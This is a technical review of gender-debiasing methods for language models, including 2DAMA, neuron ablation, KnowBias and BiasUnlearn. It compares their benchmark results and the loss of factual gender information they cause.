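Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, made two changes. DAMA-LEACE replaces partial least squares with LEACE, so nobody has to choose the number of directions in advance. 2DAMA then adds protection for factual gender. It works as follows:

1. Put 219 professions without a factual gender into 11 templates, which gives 2,409 stereotype prompts. Put 26 words such as "king" and "queen" into the same templates, which gives 286 factual prompts.
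2. For each prompt, compute the layer's output and the gendered values, as in DAMA.
3. Rescale the outputs as LEACE does, and compute their covariance with the gendered values, once for the stereotype prompts and once for the factual prompts.
4. Put the two covariance matrices side by side and apply singular value decomposition, which splits them into perpendicular dimensions. Each dimension has some covariance with stereotypes and some with factual gender.
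5. Spare a dimension if its stereotype covariance is less than t times its factual covariance, where t is the bias-to-feature threshold.
6. Build a projection that deletes the remaining dimensions, and multiply the layer's weights by it.

Suppose that a dimension has a factual covariance of 0.8. With t = 0.05, 2DAMA spares it only if its stereotype covariance is below 0.04. With t = 1, anything below 0.8 is enough. A higher threshold therefore keeps more factual gender and also more of the stereotype. (One passage in the paper words the rule the other way round, but this version fits the paper's results.)

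The theorem behind the method covers only the case where stereotypes and factual gender lie in perpendicular directions after the rescaling. In that case, deleting one leaves the covariance with the other unchanged. The researchers also assume that the two signals are independent once the vector is known, which they consider unlikely in a real model. When a dimension carries both signals, 2DAMA has to keep or delete all of it. SPLICE avoids this choice by using an oblique projection.

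### What was left in each layer

In Llama 2 13B, the researchers edited layers 26 to 37 of 40 with t = 0.05. These are four of the twelve layers:

| Layer | Dimensions erased | Dimensions spared | Stereotype covariance removed | Factual covariance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 712 | 12 | 99.6% | 69.4% |
| 28 | 782 | 22 | 99.0% | 62.4% |
| 31 | 304 | 12 | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| 36 | 406 | 20 | 98.9% | 54.0% |

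The edit deletes hundreds of dimensions instead of one because the attribute is a long vector of gendered values rather than a two-class label, and the edit must remove every direction that covaries with any part of that vector.

The paper lists 12 dimensions in layer 26 as "preserved", which means only that the edit did not change them. They are well chosen, since they hold 30.6% of the factual covariance and just 0.4% of the stereotype covariance. But 2DAMA erased 712 other dimensions, which held the remaining 69.4% of the factual covariance. On average over the twelve layers, it removed 61% of the factual covariance.

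Limisiewicz and colleagues describe factual gender as concentrated in a few strong dimensions and stereotypes as spread thinly over many. The strongest dimensions match this description, but most of the factual-gender covariance lies in dimensions that also encode stereotypes. This fits the overlapping circuits that Veloso and Schütze found in Llama-3.1-8B.

The behavioural tests do show the loss, although it looks smaller there:

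| Model | Method | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 33.6 | 21.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 27.3 | 21.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 22.9 | 23.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 22.9 | 23.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 | 19.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 26.4 | 18.94 |
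| Llama 2 13B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 | 19.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 | 19.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 20.3 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 | – |

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA removed 61% of the factual covariance from the edited layers, but the factual coefficient fell by only 36%, probably because the edit changes only what twelve feed-forward layers add to the model's vectors. Attention and the unedited layers can still carry the gender of "king" to the output.

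Protection did help in this model. DAMA-LEACE halved the factual coefficient, and 2DAMA restored 0.047 of it, but also 0.021 of the stereotype coefficient. In Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA restored slightly more of the stereotype (0.056) than of factual gender (0.052), so it seems to have erased less of both signals rather than separated them. In Llama 2 7B, both changes were small, and plain DAMA kept the most factual gender because it was the weakest edit.

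Perplexity is again a poor measure of these changes. Under 2DAMA, it rose by only about 1% in Llama 2 13B, although the model lost a third of its factual coefficient. In Llama 2 7B, it rose by 11%. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that some of the increase may come from test texts that mention men more often than women, which would favour a biased model.

Question answering accuracy fell slightly more. On the easy half of the ARC science questions, 2DAMA lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.5% in Llama 2 7B, from 72.6% to 71.2% in Llama 2 13B and from 67.1% to 63.5% in Llama 3 8B. The published column headings appear to swap the easy and hard halves. DAMA-LEACE lowered accuracy about as much, and plain DAMA a little less. The researchers suspect they edited too many layers of Llama 3. On MMLU, which they report only for Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 34.0% with 2DAMA and to 35.2%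 with DAMA.

### Translating "the doctor"

English sentences can often leave a person's gender unstated, but a translator into German usually has to choose between "der Arzt" (a male doctor) and "die Ärztin" (a female doctor). In "The doctor finished her shift", "her" indicates that the doctor is female, so "der Arzt" is a mistranslation. "The doctor is busy" leaves the gender open, so either word is acceptable, but a model that always picks "der Arzt" is following a stereotype.

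Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, argue that an ideal model would strongly favour the correct gendered form when the source states a gender and give both forms equal probability when it does not. They found that models which translate stated gender well are not necessarily uncertain when gender is unstated, and that debiasing affects the two cases independently.

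When the source text gives no gender, models tend to choose the masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which does not mark gender, into Spanish and French. The models overused the masculine most consistently for "housekeeper", although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour market are women. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models consistently made feminine. Stereotypes also differ between countries. In a preprint of their paper, Limisiewicz and colleagues note that women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 2021, but only 36% in the United States.

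To test 2DAMA on translation, the researchers edited ALMA-R, a translation model built from Llama 2 13B. They used WinoMT, a test derived partly from WinoBias. Each English sentence in it has a pronoun that indicates one person's gender. The stereotype gap is the difference in score between occupations that fit the stereotype and those that go against it. The gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women, so a negative value means a higher score for women. Zero is ideal for both gaps. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality, used here for translation from English.

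| Language | Method | Stereotype gap | Gender gap | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| German | DAMA-LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| German | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| German | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |
| Czech | None | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| Czech | DAMA-LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

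The stereotype gap fell in every case, but COMET scores for translation out of English dropped by 1 to 2 points. Translation quality into English barely changed. More worryingly, DAMA-LEACE raised the gender gap in Czech from 2.1 to 17.7, as we would expect if the model had become worse at using "she" and fallen back on masculine forms. Sparing more dimensions reduced the gap to 7.2, still well above the original. In German, the low threshold kept the gap near its starting point, while the high one overshot to a 10-point gap in favour of women.

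Edits computed in one language carried over to others, along with their side effects. An edit computed from German prompts alone cut the stereotype gap in Czech from 26.3 to 15.1 but raised the gender gap to 21.6. With English, German and Czech prompts together, the stereotype gap in Russian fell from 10.2 to 1.3, while the gender gap rose from 25.7 to 33.4.

A stereotype gap of 1.3 could come from near-perfect debiasing or from ignoring the pronouns. WinoMT has equal numbers of men and women in its stereotypical and anti-stereotypical halves. A model that made every occupation masculine would therefore score the same on both halves and have no stereotype gap, while getting every woman's gender wrong.

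Differences between groups also do not show how often a model is right. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested unedited models on WinoMT from English into Italian. Llama 2 7B chose the correct gender for 80.8% of men and 23.3% of women. They also scored counterfactual pairs, counting a pair as correct only if the model translated the occupation correctly with both "he" and "she". Llama 2 7B got 13.1% of pairs right, and TowerInstruct, a version of it trained further for translation, got 36.7%. The 2DAMA experiments include no score of this kind, so they do not show whether the edited models still change "der Arzt" to "die Ärztin" when "his" becomes "her".

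## Switching off neurons that predict gender

2DAMA lost much of the model's factual gender information because that information overlaps with stereotypes in a layer's output. Veloso and Schütze looked for the same overlap in smaller parts of a model. They built the GKnow benchmark to find the connections and neurons a model uses to infer gender from a stereotype, and to see whether it uses different ones when the text states a gender. They then switched off the neurons that mattered most for stereotypes, because earlier researchers had reported good results from debiasing models this way.

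### Twenty kinds of prompt

GKnow crosses five kinds of gender cue with five kinds of word to predict. The main experiments used two kinds of prediction, pronouns and genders:

| Cue | Pronoun prediction | Gender prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stated gender | The woman is nice, isn't [she] | – |
| Pronoun | – | She identifies as [female] |
| First name | Mary is nice, isn't [she] | Mary identifies as [female] |
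| Gendered noun | The sister is nice, isn't [she] | The sister identifies as [female] |
| Stereotyped word | The nurse is nice, isn't [she] | The nurse identifies as [female] |

In the other prompts, the word to predict is a name, a gendered noun or a stereotyped word. The cue and the predicted word are never of the same kind, which leaves 20 combinations. A prompt counts as stereotypical if either is a stereotyped word, and as factual otherwise. The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "assertive".

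The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts. Veloso and Schütze used 6,294 of them to find the relevant parts of each model and another 698 for testing. They concentrated on pronouns and genders because the models gave the expected name or noun a probability below 0.3%.

The "expected" word is the correct answer in the factual half of the benchmark, but in the stereotypical half it is only the word that fits the stereotype. A debiased model should therefore favour it less on stereotypical prompts.

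### Circuits for stereotypes and facts

To find a circuit, the researchers paired each prompt with a version whose subject had the opposite gender. They estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in output between the two versions, and ranked the connections. They started with the top 10,000, less than 1% of the total, and added more until the circuit alone reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on the task, a measure called faithfulness.

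Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task performs another. If a model handled stereotypes and facts separately, a circuit for one should do badly on the other. The table gives the results for the most relevant pairs, where 1 means full recovery:

| Circuit found for | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from stereotyped words | Gender from pronouns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
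| Gender from pronouns | Gender from stereotyped words | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Gender from stereotyped words | Gender from gendered nouns | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gender from gendered nouns | Gender from stereotyped words | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pronoun from stereotyped words | Pronoun from gendered nouns | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Pronoun from gendered nouns | Pronoun from stereotyped words | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The stereotype circuit fully recovers performance on pronouns in Olmo, as it does in Llama. In Llama, it even did better than the pronoun task's own circuit, which scored 0.91.

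This result is less conclusive than it looks, because the pronoun circuit recovered only 42% of Llama's performance on stereotyped words. The two circuits also share only 8% of their combined connections. The stereotype circuit is probably much larger and contains most of the pronoun circuit. A large enough circuit might reproduce many related behaviours, even if the model treats stereotypes and facts differently.

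The comparison between stereotyped words and gendered nouns is better evidence of overlap, because recovery was high in both directions and in both models. The prediction task also affected recovery more than the source of the gender did. In Llama, the circuit for choosing a pronoun after a stereotyped word recovered only 37% of the performance at assigning a gender to stereotyped words, while the circuit for assigning a gender to gendered nouns recovered 71%.

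### Ablating 50 neurons

In these experiments, a neuron is one of the intermediate values that a feed-forward layer computes. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 of them. Veloso and Schütze ranked the neurons using integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the expected word. They then took the neurons that ranked highest for predicting gender from stereotyped words and set their activations to zero, a form of ablation.

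The table gives the average probabilities, in per cent, before and after ablating 50 neurons. The neutral word is "they" for pronouns and "person" for genders.

| Model | Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stereotypical | 67.66 → 47.03 | 28.90 → 23.81 | 3.43 → 29.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 91.49 → 79.86 | 7.17 → 12.38 | 1.33 → 7.77 |
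| Olmo-7b | Stereotypical | 63.66 → 56.26 | 26.62 → 31.11 | 9.72 → 12.63 |
| Olmo-7b | Factual | 90.07 → 82.80 | 7.95 → 13.49 | 1.98 → 3.71 |

The three probabilities add up to 100, so they are shares among three candidate words and not ordinary next-token probabilities.

The ablation weakened the models' use of stated gender more than their preference for the stereotype, as measured by the ratio of the expected word's average probability to that of the opposite-gender word. In Llama, this ratio fell from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual prompts and from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotypical ones. In Olmo, it fell from 11.3 to 6.1 on factual prompts and from 2.4 to 1.8 on stereotypical ones. The expected word in Llama lost more probability on stereotypical prompts (20.6 points) than on factual ones (11.6 points), but the opposite-gender word also lost probability on the stereotypical prompts.

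Most of the probability that the stereotyped word lost in Llama went to the neutral word. This could be an improvement, since "The nurse said that they" doesn't specify a gender. However, about half of the pronoun templates end in "isn't" or "doesn't", and "they" is ungrammatical after those words.

The changes were large enough to alter some of Llama's predictions. Before the ablation, it ranked the correct word above the opposite-gender and neutral words on every factual test prompt. Afterwards, it ranked the opposite-gender word highest on 5.5% of them and the neutral word highest on another 4.9%.

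In Olmo, ablating the first ten neurons produced almost all of the benefit. It lowered the expected word's share to 56.29% on stereotypical prompts and to 85.52% on factual prompts. Ablating 40 more barely changed the share on stereotypical prompts (56.26%) but did further harm on factual prompts, where the share fell to 82.80%.

Switching off neurons also made Olmo's grammar worse. Veloso and Schütze ablated just five neurons and listed the model's ten most likely next words on prompts that call for a pronoun after a stereotyped word. The number of personal pronouns in these lists fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

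### Why the damage was hard to avoid

Ablating 50 random neurons had no significant effect, so the damage came from the particular neurons chosen. A more informative control ablated 50 of the neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped words but not for any other kind of cue. This changed almost nothing. On stereotypical prompts, the expected word's share in Llama went from 67.67% to 67.96%. If a model stored stereotypes separately, ablating these neurons should have reduced the bias without affecting factual gender.

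Most of the neurons that matter for stereotypes also matter for other gender predictions. Of the 100 neurons ranked highest for assigning a gender to stereotyped words, 57 in Llama and 76 in Olmo also ranked in the top 100 for gendered nouns.

The output of one neuron in Olmo directly makes "she", "her" and "herself" more likely and "he", "his" and "himself" less likely. The neuron was important for choosing a pronoun after a stereotyped word, a gendered noun or a name. A neuron like this seems to carry the inferred gender but not whether the evidence was a stereotyped word like "nurse" or a gendered noun like "waitress", so zeroing it affects pronoun predictions after both.

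The damage depends on the type of ablation. Replacing the 50 activations with their averages instead of zeros did less damage to Llama's factual gender predictions, where the expected word's share fell only to 88.20%, but far more to Olmo's, where it fell to 57.53%. Both methods can put a model into internal states that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from that disruption rather than from the loss of gender information.

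Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable debiasing method and caution against using it unfiltered and on its own. I think the evidence supports this for neurons chosen by their effect on stereotypes. Changing what a neuron responds to, or removing only part of its output, might still work.

### A loss that stereotype tests miss

The same ablation looks better on tests that cover only stereotypes, which don't measure the errors on factual prompts. On 104 gender items from StereoSet, Llama originally preferred the stereotypical completion 68 times, the anti-stereotypical one 21 times and the unrelated one 15 times. After the ablation of 50 neurons, the counts were 63, 24 and 17. The changes in average probability were not statistically significant, but they were in the direction that debiasing aims for. Llama preferred the expected word on 79% of GKnow's stereotypical prompts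 before the ablation and 53% after it.

DiFair is a benchmark designed to expose this kind of loss. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, collected sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and hid one gendered word in each. In 984 of the sentences, the rest of the text determines the gender of the missing word. In the other 1,522, it leaves the gender open. For each sentence, DiFair takes the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word, and computes the absolute difference between their probabilities:

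- The gender-specific score is the average difference on sentences that determine the gender. It should be high.
- The gender-neutral score is 1 minus the average difference on sentences that leave it open. It should also be high.

The gender invariance score (GIS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

GIS = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

A model that always gives both genders the same probability has a perfect neutral score but a specific score of zero, so its GIS is zero. A human annotator reached a GIS of 93.85 out of 100, while the best original model reached 70.01.

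The specific score measures confidence rather than correctness. Because it uses the absolute difference, a model that is sure of the wrong gender scores as well as one that is sure of the right gender. The neutral score can rise simply because all gendered words become less likely, a problem that also affects the gap between "he" and "she" in earlier tests.

Veloso and Schütze used the 63 neutral and 49 gender-specific sentences in which the missing word comes last, because Llama and Olmo process text only from left to right. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, before and after they ablated 50 neurons. The last row gives the GIS calculated from these gaps.

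| | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on neutral sentences | 6.48 → 2.23 | 9.63 → 4.78 |
| Gap on gender-specific sentences | 45.57 → 15.30 | 48.26 → 26.74 |
| GIS | 61.3 → 26.5 | 62.9 → 41.8 |

In Llama, the neutral and specific gaps both shrank by about two thirds. In Olmo, the neutral gap shrank by 50% and the specific gap by 45%. The ablation seems to have weakened gender predictions overall, largely regardless of whether the text justified them. A researcher who measured only the neutral sentences would see bias fall by half or more, even though the combined score fell sharply in both models.

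Zakizadeh and colleagues had found similar losses with other debiasing methods in older models that fill in hidden words. These are their results for BERT-base:

| Method | Gender-specific | Gender-neutral | GIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.50 | 60.46 | 59.97 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
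| ADELE | 34.32 | 80.21 | 48.08 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 |

Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model on additional text with the gendered words swapped, and ADELE uses such text to train small add-on modules. The specific score fell by about 24 points with both methods. In principle, neither should make the model worse at following a stated gender, because a complete swap turns "the woman ... she" into "the man ... he", which is still consistent. One possible reason for the drop is that swaps based on word lists can miss some cues, such as names, leaving text in which the name and the pronoun disagree.

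Auto-Debias had the highest neutral score and by far the lowest specific score. It searches for prompts on which the predictions for men and women differ most, then trains the model to make those predictions equal. Its developers had reported no loss on GLUE, a set of general language-understanding tasks, which suggests that general tests can miss this damage just as stereotype tests do.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, was the least harmful of these methods in BERT-base, but its effect was unpredictable. It raised RoBERTa-base's GIS from 64.78 to 66.37 but cut BERT-large's from 61.61 to 32.40.

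The evidence from newer models is limited. The StereoSet and DiFair samples contain only 104 and 112 items, so a few sentences can noticeably change the averages. Both models in the ablation experiments are fairly small by current standards, and all the texts are in English. In a language with grammatical gender, a model might separate the two kinds of information differently.

### Strengthening neurons that recognise bias

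If stereotypes and factual gender use the same neurons, one option is to leave those neurons alone. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, proposed a method of this kind, called KnowBias. They start from the observation that a model can often recognise a statement as biased and still produce biased text. KnowBias strengthens neurons that help with the recognition:

1. Write 45 yes/no questions that combine five topics, such as problem-solving, with three question types and three attributes: gender, race and religion. For example, the answer to "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?" should be "no". The other two question types ask whether it is biased to believe that one group has better skills than another, and the answer should be "yes".
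2. Use integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to the expected answers. For most models, a neuron qualifies if its score is at least 10% of the highest score on at least 10% of the questions about one attribute.
3. Combine the neurons found for the three attributes, and multiply their activations by a constant whenever the model runs. The constant is 2 for the two Llama models and 3.5 for Qwen.

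KnowBias changes no weights and needs no examples of stereotypes. But "yes" is the expected answer to 30 of the 45 questions, so some of the neurons it strengthens may simply promote "yes". KnowBias did better than a version that strengthened randomly chosen neurons, but this comparison doesn't rule that out.

The table gives the results for gender, rescaled to percentages. BBQ is a question-answering test in which only some texts contain enough information to answer the question. CrowS-Pairs measures how strongly a model favours the more stereotypical of two similar sentences. The last two columns are ICAT scores, which combine the stereotype score and the LM score.

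| Model | BBQ, too little information (ideal 0) | BBQ, enough information (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet, next sentence (ideal 100) | StereoSet, fill the blank (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.7 → −0.2 | −69.2 → −55.0 | 79.2 → 66.7 | 70.0 → 85.9 | 72.3 → 78.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.9 → −0.4 | −94.7 → −89.6 | 78.3 → 59.5 | 73.5 → 83.0 | 51.7 → 56.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.4 → −0.3 | −90.7 → −71.0 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 54.1 → 61.8 | 51.5 → 62.4 |

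Fourteen of the 15 scores improved, although some of the changes on BBQ's first set of texts are within the margin of error. Across all three attributes, KnowBias had the best average rank among eight debiasing methods on every model.

The effect on general ability was mixed. Pan and colleagues tested the models on four sets of common-sense and science questions, and compared KnowBias with CRISPR, a method that switches off neurons linked to biased answers. These are the average accuracies over the four tests, in per cent:

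| Model | Original | KnowBias | CRISPR for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 60.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 87.0 | 84.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 63.7 | 65.5 |

Strengthening neurons therefore did not always preserve accuracy better than suppressing them. On Llama-3.1-8B, KnowBias lowered accuracy by almost 3 points, while CRISPR lowered it by about 1. But CRISPR also reduced gender bias much less, so KnowBias may still offer the better trade-off. The paper marks any accuracy loss of at least 5% relative to the original model. KnowBias has no losses that large, but four of its 12 results show losses between 4.8% and 5%.

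KnowBias largely avoids the entanglement problem, because it does not try to separate "nurse" from "waitress". Its success therefore depends on whether the strengthened neurons affect predictions of factual gender. They may not, since they seem to have little to do with gender itself. Neurons found with questions about race alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's ICAT score for gender from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than those found with questions about gender.

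But the main benchmarks don't test whether a model still predicts "she" after "the waitress". BBQ's texts that give enough information to answer the question come closest to testing whether a model uses stated facts, but the paper reports a bias score for them, not accuracy. Pan and colleagues also report favourable results on Difference Awareness, which tests whether models treat groups differently when they should, but it doesn't test pronouns.

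One KnowBias example is a reason for caution. In a StereoSet item about race, Llama-3.2-3B originally gave an 84% probability to a man taking food to a homeless shelter and 11% to the same man looking for a car to steal. After KnowBias, each had a probability of about 50%. The original model had favoured the anti-stereotypical completion, so evening out the two made the stereotype much more likely. Evening out "he" and "she" in the same way after "waitress" would be an error.

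## What debiasing costs across models and methods

KnowBias raised accuracy on one model and lowered it on two others, so a test on a single model is weak evidence of how a method usually affects accuracy. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) compared four methods on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 runs, they targeted one kind of bias (gender, profession, race or religion) and then measured all four.

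### Four methods on ten models

Logit steering is a version of subspace debiasing. Chand and colleagues found the main direction in which pairs such as "He is" and "She is" differ, and removed it from the vectors in the second-to-last layer.

They use "activation patching" to mean deleting the same direction in each of the last five layers. Elsewhere, the term usually means copying internal values from one run of a model into another, as in the causal tracing behind DAMA.

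BiasEdit, which Xu, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains small "editor" networks to compute changes to some of the model's weights. One loss pushes the model to give the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions equal probability. Another penalizes changes to its predictions on neutral completions.

The debiasing prompts are instructions placed before the text. The gender prompt is an instruction to respond without stereotypes, and it includes examples, such as that an engineer could be any gender.

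The test was the half of StereoSet in which each completion is a full sentence. The table shows how often each method lowered the stereotype score for the bias it targeted:

| Method | Runs in which the score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 29 of 40 |
| Debiasing prompt | 18 of 40 |
| Activation patching | 17 of 40 |
| Logit steering | 14 of 40 |

A method that moved the score at random would lower it about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. But its result may overstate how well it works, because its editors seem to have trained on the same StereoSet items that the other methods were tested on.

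ICAT, which combines the stereotype score and the LM score, improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of runs. When profession was the target, its ICAT fell by 3.16 points on average. Chand and colleagues attribute this to damage to the models' language ability. But ICAT also falls when a model becomes more stereotyped, so the average alone doesn't show which happened.

The LM score fell on average in seven of the ten models. This version of the score is lenient, because a model passes an item if it ranks either meaningful completion above the unrelated one. It could rank the unrelated "Dogs have funny tails" above the anti-stereotypical completion and still pass. A model that ranked the three completions at random would score 67, not the 50 stated in the paper.

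Some of the failures may be due to the set-up rather than to debiasing in general. The race direction came from pairs such as "Black person" and "White person", but one of StereoSet's race items begins "My neighbor is Hispanic". Seven of the ten models were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that a prompt had little effect on them.

Other work reports better results from editing internal vectors. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) derives its direction from prompts that describe the model as "very accepting" or "very prejudiced", and reports that this beats prompting on StereoSet and the question-answering test BBQ. The result comes from the paper's own comparison of its method with alternatives. Still, a direction for prejudice may differ from the direction for gender, so editing along it might do less damage to factual gender information.

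### Model size and untargeted biases

Interventions also changed biases they didn't target. ICAT became significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations of untargeted biases. Targeting race, for example, lowered ICAT for profession by 3.20 points on average. Chand and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, in which concepts share directions because a model learns about religion, ethnicity, gender and work from the same texts.

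The 31.5% figure is more informative than the individual averages. The test has 16 combinations of targeted and measured bias, and the drops of 3.16 and 3.20 points would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. Religion showed the largest side effects in both directions, but the test has only 78 religion items, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points. The 31.5% figure does not support the paper's conclusion that debiasing worsened the models in a majority of runs.

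Two other papers report similar side effects from methods that train the model. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reduce their gender bias. Overall fairness improved, but the models became more biased about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability when the text left the answer open. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues found that training on debiased text can increase stereotyping of groups that the debiasing did not target, and that standard benchmarks often fail to detect the increase.

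Smaller models generally lost more of their LM score in the ten-model study. Chand and colleagues suggest that small models pack concepts more tightly, so any change disturbs more of them. Larger size doesn't reliably protect the score, though, since the next comparison found the opposite pattern for BiasEdit. Neither study tested models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### When language modelling collapses

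Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, introduced BiasUnlearn and tested it against four other methods. (This is not the group behind LIDAO.) BiasUnlearn trains a small add-on to the model's weights with three losses:

- The forgetting loss lowers the probability of stereotypical text. If r is that probability divided by its original value, the loss for a text is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant. It flattens out as r approaches zero, so the pressure to forget fades instead of growing without limit.
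- The retention loss is ordinary next-word training on anti-stereotypical text.
- The third loss is a KL divergence, which keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's.

The first two losses have a weight of 0.4 each, and the third has a weight of 0.2. Because the first two both push against the stereotype, the model could end up with the opposite bias. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues mix some anti-stereotypical text into the text to be forgotten. They also swap the two sets whenever the stereotype score for a kind of bias drops below 50 on a small development set.

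The table gives the stereotype score for gender (SS) and the change in LM score over all four kinds of bias. The original LM scores were 92.5, 92.3 and 94.1.

| Method | GPT-2 Large, SS | LM change | Mistral-7B, SS | LM change | Llama3-8B, SS | LM change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | – | 69.8 | – | 75.3 | – |
| Counterfactual training | 67.1 | +3.6 | 52.0 | +1.7 | 69.1 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias | 65.1 | −3.3 | 62.2 | −33.0 | 64.7 | −35.8 |
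| CAFIE | 59.2 | −3.0 | 57.6 | −5.4 | 55.4 | −5.1 |
| BiasEdit | 52.6 | −3.1 | 46.7 | −13.6 | 44.7 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 53.9 | −0.3 | 51.4 | −1.4 | 54.7 | −0.4 |

Self-Debias prompts the model to produce biased text and then lowers the probability of words that this prompt made more likely. CAFIE computes predictions for versions of the text that mention other groups and evens out the predictions.

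After BiasEdit, Llama3-8B preferred the unrelated completion in 32% of comparisons, up from 6%. After Self-Debias, it did so in 42%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. BiasEdit did much more damage to the two larger models than to GPT-2 Large.

ICAT would hide the BiasEdit collapse. The overall stereotype score fell from 67.7 to 45.2, so the formula gives 61.5 for the edited model and 60.8 for the original. (The published figure for the edited model is 72.8, which doesn't follow from the two component scores.)

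BiasUnlearn changed the LM score by only 0.2 to 1.42 points across four models, but its developers ran this test themselves, and their training closely resembled it. They trained BiasUnlearn on StereoSet items, using the same kinds of completion that the LM score compares, and used the stereotype score to decide when to swap the training sets. They ran the competing methods mostly with their published settings. BiasEdit's large losses are more credible, because Chand and colleagues also found that its effects varied widely and that one of its runs lowered the LM score by more than 20%.

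The stereotype score can be misleading on its own. Without the retention loss, GPT-2 Large had a stereotype score of 47.6, closer to the ideal of 50 than the 53.7 it had with the full method. But its LM score was 57.7, compared with 93.0 with the full method.

Tests other than StereoSet also suggest that BiasUnlearn did little general damage. On MT-bench, where another model grades conversations out of 10, a chat version of Llama3-8B fell from 7.83 to 7.68, and one of Mistral-7B from 6.60 to 6.49. Scores on six classification tasks changed by at most five points, but each task used only 200 examples. On one of these tasks, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, both chat models started with an F1 score of about 0.22 out of 1, so their scores had little room to fall.

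### Training on preferences and subtracting weights

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight debiasing methods by the answers chat models gave, not by the probabilities of fixed completions. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to favor one response over another. For the prompt "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the preferred continuation describes a young woman and the rejected one describes an older white man.

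Another method was task-vector editing. The researchers trained a copy of the model to be biased, subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights, and then subtracted that difference from the original weights. This works only if the difference consists mostly of bias.

The table shows changes in percentage points. The bias-free score is the share of answers to BBQ questions that did not follow the stereotype. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a text, and COPA consists of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect.

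| Model | DPO: bias-free score | BoolQ | COPA | Task vector: bias-free score | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.2 | +0.3 | −1 | +30.4 | −22.6 | −34 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.6 | −0.6 | 0 | +8.7 | −11.0 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.9 | +0.3 | +1 | +20.3 | −14.5 | −13 |
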